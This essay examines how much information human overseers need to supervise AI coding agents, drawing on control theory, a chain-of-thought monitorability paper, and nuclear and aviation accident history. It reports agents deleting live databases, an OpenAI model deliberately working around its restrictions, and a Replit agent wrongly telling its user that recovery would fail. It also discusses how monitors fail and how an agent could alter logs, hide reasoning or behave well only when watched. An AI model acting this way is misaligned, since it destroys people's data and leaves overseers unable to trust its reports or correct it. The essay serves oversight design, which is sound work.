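# How much information about internal state human overseers need to supervise advanced AI systems safely

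## What is an AI overseer trying to find out, and from what?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training process sets rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Overseers see almost nothing of what happens inside such a system between a request and its response. How much of this activity they need to see before they can step in safely is unsettled. Versions of this question are much older than AI. Control engineers, reactor operators, pilots and managers have all had to run things they could not fully observe.

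### A coding agent and three engineers

Three engineers at a software company might supervise a coding agent, an AI system that uses tools over many steps instead of giving a single answer. The agent has internet access and a shell (a text window for running commands on a computer), so it can install software, send data to outside services and delete things. If the engineers give it a job in the morning, such as repairing the test version of a booking system, it may run several hundred commands before lunch while they do other work.

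In April 2026 an arrangement of this sort failed at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews (2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's database and caused an outage of more than 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, hit a login credential mismatch, and deleted a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway, with a single call. The volume turned out to hold live customer data. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

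At any moment the engineers can let the agent continue or intervene by asking it (or the colleague who set the task) what a step is for, blocking the next command, pausing the whole session, or having the developer retrain the model. Information about the agent matters for safety only if it can change what the engineers do. It also has to arrive in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a perfect record of the call that reached somebody's screen after ten seconds would have been too late to stop it. The same record is still useful for slower decisions, such as where to keep backups and which credentials an agent may hold.

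Overseers also need different facts for different decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check on the company's own coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal beyond anything the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page. Or it may be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and to make that decision it is enough to know that the command is destructive and that nobody asked for it. Decisions about retraining depend mostly on the reason, because a hijacked agent calls for better defences against planted text, while a misaligned one might call for withdrawing the model.

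### Oversight, supervision and control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Partly in response to such rules, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to adequately reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

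In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead use "supervision" as the umbrella term. It covers control, which works before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which either belongs to management and policy or reviews what has already happened. When a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for a patient, Gaube and colleagues call the whole process real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would probably call the watching oversight and the correction control. The two groups disagree less than their terms suggest. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight prevents nothing without a control to back it up, and Gaube and colleagues require that overseers have both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do so. They warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means.

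The overseer is the person or team responsible for noticing when an AI system is going wrong and stepping in. A monitor is a person or program that reads information about the system and raises an alarm. The three engineers together are one overseer, and they may rely on many monitors, some of them AI models.

### What there is to observe

An overseer can most easily see the agent's outputs, meaning the text and code it returns, and its actions, meaning the commands it runs and the requests it sends. The software around the model carries out each command and can write it to a log. The log is a measurement because a line appears when a command runs, whatever the model wrote about it. But logs have gaps. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the log may show only one harmless-looking line, which is why Anthropic's check also evaluates the script's contents. A log also stops being a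 measurement once the agent can edit it or switch it off, and the same check has a rule against disabling logging.

The next source of evidence is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. OpenAI explains in its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that its reasoning models learn to think before answering through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. With training, the models get better at trying different strategies in that text and recognising their own mistakes.

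The status of this text is awkward. Later steps depend on it, so it is partly the work itself. Taken as an explanation of why the agent does something, it is the system's own report, and nothing about how it comes into being guarantees that it is true or complete. (How much it helps monitors in practice is something researchers have measured.)

Beneath the text, a model consists of numbers. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it combines the input text with the weights, layer after layer. They differ for every input and vanish after use unless somebody stores them. An agent's internal state is everything inside the system that affects what it does next, including what it represents about its task, its situation and its aims. Weights and activations make up most of that state,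 together with the text so far and any notes the agent has saved. An overseer with access to weights and activations can measure them exactly, without trusting anything the model writes. But they come without labels, so no single activation is marked "this volume is safe to delete". And a team that rents a model over the internet usually receives neither weights nor activations.

The last source is the training record, which covers the data, the scoring rules and the sequence of training runs. It documents what developers did to the model as they built it, but doesn't directly show what the model learned. It is useful for explaining behaviour after the fact. In 2026, after AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the research group METR called for independent investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to ask, among other things, whether particular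 reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

The difference between measurement and self-report is clear when something goes wrong and people ask the agent to explain. Crane asked Cursor for an explanation and got a fluent confession, which Computing reprinted. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That may well be right, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, by the same process that produces all its other text, so the confession alone cannot establish what led to the deletion. Railway's handling of the call is a different kind of evidence because it does not come from the agent's own account.

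In an earlier case, an agent's self-report was wrong. Fortune (2025) described how an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. He couldn't tell whether the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options, but the difference didn't matter for his purposes, because attempting the restore tested the claim directly.

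### Catches and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of real problems that it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and, separately, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The company published percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

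| Commands tested | Blocked | Let through | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 harmful | about 43 | about 9 | recall: 83% |
| 10,000 ordinary | about 40 | about 9,960 | false-alarm rate: 0.4% |

A monitor's miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate, and vice versa, since a monitor that blocks everything misses nothing. Anthropic's check works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the harmful actions when used alone and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, or about 850 calls. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter flagged cut the wrongly blocked calls to 40 but raised the miss rate to 17%.

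With only 52 cases, the recall figure is imprecise: a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Recall may also be overstated, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The test therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which are plausibly harder to detect. The table doesn't show what fraction of alarms are real, because that depends on how rare harmful commands are. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, the engineers would see nearly fifty false alarms for every true one.

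### Information that exists, arrives and sinks in

People often confuse three separate questions: how much information exists about a system, how much of it reaches the overseer, and how much the overseer understands. A company that calls its agent "transparent" could be referring to any of the three.

Anthropic's check deliberately withholds some available information from the model that does the monitoring. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because persuasive text could sway the verdict, and the results that tools return, because hostile instructions tend to appear there. Restoring both made the check worse on the test set of overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the prose and tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the check then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Removing information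 can therefore improve monitoring, depending on what is removed. The drawback is that if an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Overseers can also have the information they need and fail to act on it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Most testers approved it, although the command was on the screen in plain text, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic has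 an interest in this result. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers guarding their own database may do better.

Manheim and Homewood point out that another review can make up for a reviewer who misses something through inattention, but not for reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise a given type of failure. Their example is close to the three engineers' situation. When a language model changes code in a complex system, often even the people actively developing that system do not understand the effects. Manheim and Homewood conclude that watching such changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, though testing the code may be.

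### Before release and during use

Developers examine a model before they release it, and overseers supervise it while it runs. Testers can repeat a situation a hundred times, vary one detail, and study activations for weeks, but they have to imagine the situations the model will face in use. Overseers can observe the real situation, but it happens only once and they have limited time to assess it.

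OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. The behaviour appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no recall or false-alarm rate, so outsiders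 can't tell how large the improvement was.

The engineers can approve each command before it runs, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks odd. The choice determines how quickly they need information. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, says that new users already let about 20% of sessions run without approving individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that people approve fewer steps and interrupt more often as they gain experience. Interrupting works for an agent that drifts off course over forty minutes, but it can't prevent a nine-second deletion, which has to be checked before it runs.

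### Faults and opposition

Many of the known incidents with coding agents look like ordinary faults. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes these incidents to overeagerness and wrote, when describing its check, that it did not see misaligned models in practice at the time, though it was judging its own products.

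An agent can evidently act against its overseers without a hostile aim and without hiding anything, so the line between a fault and opposition is not always clear. OpenAI's long-running model deliberately worked around restrictions, against the wishes of the people who had set them, to finish a task a user had given it. In one case it openly described what it was doing, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

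An overseer deciding what to watch needs to know whether watching changes the evidence. A cracked pipe leaks the same way with or without a gauge on it, but an agent that works against its overseers, and can represent what they see, may behave well where they look and badly elsewhere. Its self-reports lose their value first, followed by any log it can alter and, if it can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in tests before release. When the first odd command appears, the three engineers will rarely know whether the agent is working against them, because an eager agent and a hijacked one type the same thing when searching for a credential. Blocking the command is right in both cases, but asking the agent why it wanted the credential is a sensible next step only if it has not been hijacked.

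## Is there a minimum amount of information that safe supervision needs?

Some systems have such a minimum, and engineers can calculate it. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, includes several results showing that control is impossible with less than a certain amount of information. The oldest date from the 1950s and have nothing to do with AI. The results depend on assumptions that people often omit when they quote them as slogans, which makes the requirements sound much stricter than they are.

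### Enough different responses

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published his law of requisite variety in 1956. Variety is the number of distinct states something can be in. It can also be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. Ashby pictured a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of choices. The responder wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally one.

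Suppose the booking system's clock may be up to three hours slow, and the three engineers have two buttons. One leaves the clock alone and the other moves it forward two hours.

| Clock is slow by | If left alone | If moved forward | Best choice leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | correct | 2 hours fast | correct |
| 1 hour | 1 hour slow | 1 hour fast | 1 hour slow |
| 2 hours | 2 hours slow | correct | correct |
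| 3 hours | 3 hours slow | 1 hour slow | 1 hour slow |

The engineers know exactly how slow the clock is, but with only two buttons they can't always correct it. The four possible disturbances amount to two bits of variety, and two buttons can remove only one bit, which leaves one bit, or two possible results. With four buttons they could always get the clock right.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, gives the general formula V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety in bits, E is the outcomes that matter, D is the disturbances and R is the responses. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without anybody acting. At PocketOS, backups on a separate volume would have been buffering. Heylighen and Joslyn warn that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it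 faces, leaves out K and is false in general. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, moving at random more quickly or less quickly, yet it copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons.

Ashby's argument also requires that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The clock meets this condition, but a dangerous command does not, because blocking the command has the same result whichever of the four reasons on Anthropic's list explains it.

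So far the law covers only actions and assumes a player who sees everything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, a separate dictionary entry, states a companion law about information, that the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. If the engineers have all four buttons but their screen shows only whether the clock is at least two hours slow, they can tell only two cases apart. They can then make sensible use of only two buttons, and the one-hour error returns. The minimum amount of information depends on how many different responses the situation calls for, which may be only two even for a system with billions of internal states.

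### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

Fourteen years later, Ashby seemed to make a much stronger claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anyone designing a regulator must build a model of the system, which earlier designers had thought optional. If that were right as stated, the overseers of a neural network would need something like a working model of it.

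In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system's action and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero if the same outcome always occurs. If a regulator varies its response to the same action between two that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common. At the minimum, therefore, all of the regulator's responses to a given action must lead to the same outcome, so the designer can keep just one of them without changing the result. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each action, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

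This is a thin sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator which simply copies its input would qualify. An even emptier case is a monitor that blocks every command the agent issues. Nothing ever happens, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero and no regulator can beat it. The rule assigns one response to every event and so counts as a model of the agent, although whoever wrote it need not know anything about the agent. (It also shows that low entropy and a good result are different things.)

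Wentworth also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, which assumes away the overseer's main difficulty. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge. Conant and Ashby concede that their theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Others may do just as well without being models, but they are needlessly complex.

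Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof doesn't establish what its title claims, and they prove a different theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if some set of joint states of the agent and its environment lies wholly within the acceptable range and the pair never leaves that set once inside. One of their examples is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. An observer can interpret any such regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the regulator updates consistently in response to sensor input. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. The theorem covers every good regulator, including those with trivial beliefs, so it sets no minimum on how much a regulator must know.

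Wentworth's repair does yield a minimum, under stricter conditions. His regulator receives some data now, keeps a summary of it, and learns only later which decision it faces. To save storage, the summary should be as small as possible while still allowing the best decision. If the later decisions are varied enough, any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system will change the best choice in at least one of them. The smallest adequate summary is then equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. The three engineers need only one yes-or-no answer to decide whether to block a command, but to prepare for an investigation that nobody has yet imagined, they would have to keep all the logged information that bears on the agent's state.

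A less famous passage in the 1970 paper seems more useful for oversight than the theorem.

Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. A cow's brain can raise heat production after the blood cools, but ordinarily the nervous system detects cold at the skin and reacts before the blood temperature changes. They argue that regulation by error can never be perfect, because some error has to occur to trigger it, while regulation by cause can be perfect in principle. An overseer who first learns of a deletion from the outage it causes is regulating by error.

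### Working out what the sensors miss

Overseers often cannot measure what matters directly but can work it out from something else. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability for linear systems, in which each part of the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the parts of the current state. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations and watches its outputs for long enough can reconstruct its complete state.

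The state of a cart rolling along a straight track without friction consists of two numbers, position and speed. The speed stays the same, and each second the position grows by the speed. An observer can work out both numbers from a sensor that reads only position. If it shows 3 metres and a second later 5 metres, the cart is at 5 metres and moving at 2 metres per second. A sensor that reads only speed would always show 2 metres per second, whether the cart started at 3 metres or at 300, so no amount of computing power could recover the position from its readings.

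A short calculation gives the same answer without any experiment. It uses one pair of numbers for the sensor's current reading and another for its next reading, showing how much position and speed each contribute. For the position sensor, the pairs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which give two independent equations for two unknowns. For the speed sensor, both pairs are (0, 1), which give the same equation twice. In general, a system with n state variables is observable if n successive readings supply n independent equations.

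Many tasks do not require full observability. If the hidden part of the state halves at every step, an observer can start from any guess and wait, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of the original error is left. Engineers call a system detectable if everything its sensors miss shrinks toward zero over time. Some tasks also need only part of the state. An overseer who only has to enforce a speed limit, for example, never needs the cart's position. A system is functionally observable if its outputs determine the particular quantity somebody cares about, even if they leave the rest of the state undetermined. This is the natural version of the question for AI, since an overseer can block a command without reconstructing billions of activations. The overseer needs to know whether what they can see determines the facts that decide the intervention.

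### Bits per step

Unlike observability, the data-rate theorem takes into account how precise the readings are. It concerns a controller that must stabilize an unstable system over a digital link carrying R bits per step. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits Nair and Evans with the result that stabilization is feasible if and only if R is greater than the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes. A mode is an independent pattern of movement within the system, and |λ| is the factor by which a deviation in that pattern grows at each step without intervention.

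If a single mode grows fourfold per step, the link must carry more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits per step. Suppose the controller knows the deviation to within one centimetre. A step later, it knows it only to within four. A one-bit message cuts this range to two centimetres, and a two-bit message cuts it to one, which is where the controller started. The uncertainty shrinks only with more than two bits per step. With one bit, it doubles every step and passes ten metres after ten steps. No coding scheme can prevent this, because the controller cannot cancel a deviation that it cannot locate. Adding a second mode that doubles each step raises the minimum from 2 bits to 3, where it stays even if a hundred modes that die out by themselves are added.

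The theorem guarantees stability, which is weaker than safety. The controller could receive nothing for ten steps and then slightly more than 20 bits at once. Its average rate would still satisfy the formula, but the uncertainty would grow about a millionfold between messages, and a system that does harm at small deviations would have done it before the next message arrived.

The exact formula also applies only to a narrow class of systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes it as a result for noise-free linear systems with error-free links. For nonlinear systems, the same sum, with growth factors taken near a resting point, gives the smallest rate that holds the system at that point. Keeping such a system within a region, bringing it back from anywhere, or coping with unbounded noise is a fundamentally different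 problem from holding it at a resting point. The three engineers have no growth factors for their coding agent, so they cannot calculate a rate from the theorem. They can still learn from it that the speed at which mistakes compound matters more than the size of the system.

### Histories that look alike

A coding agent's work is more like a sequence of separate events, such as opening a file, attaching a volume, running a test or deleting something, than like continuous motion. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for such discrete-event systems in the 1980s. Their supervisor watches events as they occur and blocks some of those that could come next, but it cannot make the system do anything. There may also be events that it cannot block and events that it cannot see.

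Suppose the agent can attach either a test volume or a live one, and the log records both as "attach volume". The engineers want to allow deletion on the test volume and forbid it on the live one. A supervisor that relies only on this log can't tell which volume the agent attached, so it must either allow deletion in both cases or forbid it in both. It therefore can't enforce exactly the behaviour the engineers want.

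Feng Lin and Wonham gave the general condition in 1988. A supervisor can enforce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if two things are true:

- No event that the supervisor cannot block leads from desired behaviour to undesired behaviour.
- Whenever two desired histories look alike, any event that it can block and that could follow both of them is acceptable after both or after neither.

The PocketOS deletion illustrates the condition about blocking, since the customer could not stop it once the call had reached the hosting provider.

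When the condition about look-alike histories fails, a stricter rule may still keep the system safe. The engineers could forbid all deletions and let the agent use both volumes, or they could withdraw its credential for the live volume and let it delete freely. Both rules are safe, and neither is more permissive than the other, since each allows something the other forbids. A supervisor who sees every event always has a single least restrictive way to stay safe, but under partial observation there may be several, and someone has to decide what the agent will not be allowed to do.

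The engineers could also change the log so that it names the volume. That adds one bit per attachment and lets them allow everything they wanted to allow. How much information safe supervision needs therefore depends on how much freedom the overseers want to give the system. An overseer needs no information to supervise an agent that isn't allowed to do anything. For each permitted action that is harmless in some situations and harmful in others, the overseer needs enough information to tell those situations apart. Anthropic's automated check is an example of this tradeoff, since without the users' messages it missed less but blocked too much.

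### Faults that show themselves late

An overseer cannot see some faults when they occur and can at best detect them soon afterwards. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for such faults in discrete-event systems. A system is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, within n events after any such fault, the overseer has a record that no fault-free history could have produced.

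The coding agent might read a web page with hostile instructions planted in it, and the log might not show which pages have such instructions. If a hijacked agent always contacts an unfamiliar server within five commands, and a healthy agent never does, the hijacking is diagnosable with a delay of at most five commands. If a hijacked agent can carry on indefinitely with commands that a healthy agent might also issue, the hijacking is not diagnosable from that log. Sampath and colleagues showed how to check this in advance by constructing a machine that tracks, for every possible record, whether a fault has certainly happened, has certainly not happened, or may have happened. The system is not diagnosable if, after a fault, it can loop forever while the machine's answer stays at "may have happened".

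A bounded delay can still be long. For supervision, n must be smaller than the number of steps the fault takes to do its damage, by enough to leave someone time to respond. A log that shows each deletion as it happens makes deletions diagnosable with no delay, but without a backup, that is still too late to recover the data.

### A bound for monitors that read reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive a result about language models, which none of the earlier results concern. They consider a monitor that sees the user's request and the model's chain of thought and has to predict some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. They measure what the chain of thought adds as the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitor of this kind and the best possible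 monitor that sees only the request.

It is at least 0 and at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the request. This is the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, and the request doesn't help predict which ones. A label that marks each run as good or bad carries 0.47 bits on average. A monitor that labels every run good is right 90% of the time. To raise accuracy from 90% to 99%, a monitor needs at least 0.09²/2 = 0.004 nats, or about 0.006 bits, of information per run from the reasoning.

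That floor is very low partly because the bound is loose. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a much higher floor for the same case. An accuracy of 0.99 leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the reasoning must have supplied about 0.39 of the original 0.47 bits. Even this is tiny compared with the text the monitor reads. For a thousand runs, a list of which hundred misbehaved compresses to about 470 bits, or roughly sixty typed characters. The amount of information is therefore rarely the obstacle. The difficulty is usually in finding the relevant information among thousands of words and recognising it.

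Accuracy is also a crude target. If one run in ten is bad, a monitor with an accuracy of 0.99 could miss a tenth of the bad runs and raise no false alarms, or catch every bad run and flag about 1.1% of the good ones. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, the label carries about 0.0015 bits, and a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Bits measure uncertainty and don't account for how much damage a bad run does.

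Anwar and colleagues also show that the reasoning must be informative about the property the overseer is checking for, not just about the output. For example, a chain of thought might reveal which sorting method the agent will use without revealing whether it will hard-code the answers to the tests.

The paper attributes the difference in accuracy between real monitors and the best possible one to two sources. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from its reasoning. If the agent writes "use the trick from before" and the monitor doesn't know the trick, the gap is large. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges a given output. A monitor may foresee that the code will return stored answers for the two visible tests and still pass it as a legitimate solution. The loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of the information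 gap and the elicitation error, in nats. For this bound to guarantee a loss of no more than one percentage point, a developer would have to reduce the sum to 0.00005 nats or less, which is a demanding requirement.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models have little ability to hide messages in innocent-looking text. They cite cases in which misleading justifications distracted monitors or planted instructions took control of them. If models learn to reason in a private code, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor would remove that gap, since the copy predicts outputs exactly as the agent produces them. It would not reduce elicitation error, however, and a copy of an agent that works against its overseers may not report what it understands.

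The analysis covers properties of the output, and Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to properties of the model itself, such as whether the model can tell that it is in a test. If a property depends only on the request and the output, an ideal monitor that sees both gains nothing from also seeing the reasoning. Any benefit must then come from the reasoning being easier to interpret or arriving earlier, and the theory does not measure either.

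### What the theorems take for granted

Most of these results assume a known description of the system. To recover the cart's speed from two positions, the observer must know that nobody pushed the cart in between. If somebody did, the calculation gives the wrong speed, and the observer cannot detect the error from the two readings. Supervisory control and diagnosability require a list of everything the system might do, in every order. No such list exists for a coding agent with a shell, because it can write and run new programs. OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured, and a supervisor built from a description of the system cannot be relied on to handle behaviour that the description omits.

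Control theorists have relaxed the assumption in some cases. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (2012) treats linear systems with links that lose some messages and parameters that are uncertain within bounds, though the bounds must still be known. The data rate a controller needs then depends on the width of those bounds and the loss rate, as well as on the growth factors. The paper derives separate necessary and sufficient conditions, whereas the classical theorem gives a single exact threshold.

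Most of the theorems also assume that the system does not choose what to show, although some do allow for an opponent. Ashby's game has one, and supervisory control covers every sequence of events the system could produce, including the worst. Such a guarantee holds even if an agent deliberately takes the most damaging path available, as long as the model includes that path and the log records it as expected. It fails if the agent can change how events appear in the log.

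Guarantees that rest on averages are more fragile. The bound for chain-of-thought monitors depends on mutual information, which is a property of the runs that an agent currently produces. If the agent comes to write the same plausible reasoning before honest and dishonest work, whether through training or by design, that information falls towards zero, even though the engineers have as much text to read as before.

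## What have nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight learned about what operators must see?

Engineers can write down most of what a reactor, airliner or spacecraft might do, so these machines are closer than a coding agent to the systems in the theorems. Operators have still lost some of them because they lacked one or two facts. Investigators have reconstructed several of these losses in detail, and regulators have responded to some of them with exact lists of what instruments must measure and recorders must store.

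### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

The operators had an indicator light for the relief valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant had installed the light after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. The company had correctly recognized that its operators needed to know whether the valve was closed, but the light did not show that.

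They also could not see whether water covered the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a water-level gauge seemed unnecessary. Staff relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure. A high level there normally means that the whole system is full. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, and as pressure fell, steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank, so its gauge read high while the core was being uncovered.

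The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the water running, as a crew with no gauge and no other reason to interfere would have done.

Other readings could have corrected the operators. They had instruments for pressure and temperature, which together determine whether water boils. In control theory terms, the outputs were enough to determine whether the water in the core was boiling. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody had specifically trained the operators in the dangers of boiling in the core. The operators also discounted a high temperature reading downstream of the valve because the valve had been leaking for weeks. The commission accepted that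 they had made errors, but said that blaming them did not address the fundamental causes.

### Five functions and several dozen variables

After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a direct indicator of relief valve position, a meter showing how far the coolant was from boiling, and instruments for detecting an uncovered core. These filled the gaps the accident had exposed, but it was harder to decide what a crew would need to see in the next accident, which might involve different equipment.

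One answer was to stop making the response depend on a correct diagnosis. Older emergency procedures tended to start from a named fault, so a crew that misidentified the fault followed the wrong instructions. Plants rewrote them around symptoms, since a crew can restore water to the core without knowing where the water went. In 1982 the NRC set minimum requirements for a matching screen, the safety parameter display, which had to cover five critical safety functions:

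- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of heat from the primary system
- integrity of the reactor coolant system
- control of radioactivity
- conditions inside the containment building.

Five is a manageable number, and it stays the same however many pipes and pumps a plant has. Early in the accident, more than a hundred alarms went off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

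The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.97, heavily revised in December 1980, covers the instruments that must keep working during an accident. It lists several dozen variables and sorts them into five types by what operators need to learn from them.

| Type | What operators learn from the readings |
|---|---|
| A | When to take a necessary action that no automatic system will take |
| B | Whether the plant is carrying out its safety functions |
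| C | Whether a barrier against the release of radioactive material is failing |
| D | Whether individual safety systems are working |
| E | How much radioactive material is escaping |

The guide also sets measuring ranges for instruments. An instrument designed for normal operation may fail when its reading becomes important. At Three Mile Island, several instruments went off scale, and the plant computer printed question marks for core temperatures above 700°F. Under the 1980 revision, new plants should be able to measure core exit temperatures up to 2,300°F.

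Under the guide, the most important variables need duplicate channels, backup power, and equipment that can survive an earthquake and the conditions inside a damaged plant. The safety parameter display didn't have to meet those standards, and crews had to train to manage without it. Regulators thus wanted crews to have both a simple summary and a larger set of trustworthy measurements. In 2006 the NRC moved from a fixed list of variables towards criteria for choosing them, which made the guide easier to apply to new reactor designs.

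The engineers supervising a coding agent could borrow the method. They might watch whether the live data is intact, whether a separate backup exists and whether any credentials have left the company, instead of trying to follow several hundred commands. They would still need to measure each of these in a way that the agent could not alter.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, paused when the pilots corrected it, and then pushed again.

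This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and 189 people died. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the faulty sensor read 21 degrees higher than the other. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. They didn't know it existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual except in a list of abbreviations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to the omission, but the FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds.

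Boeing had also intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. According to the US House committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

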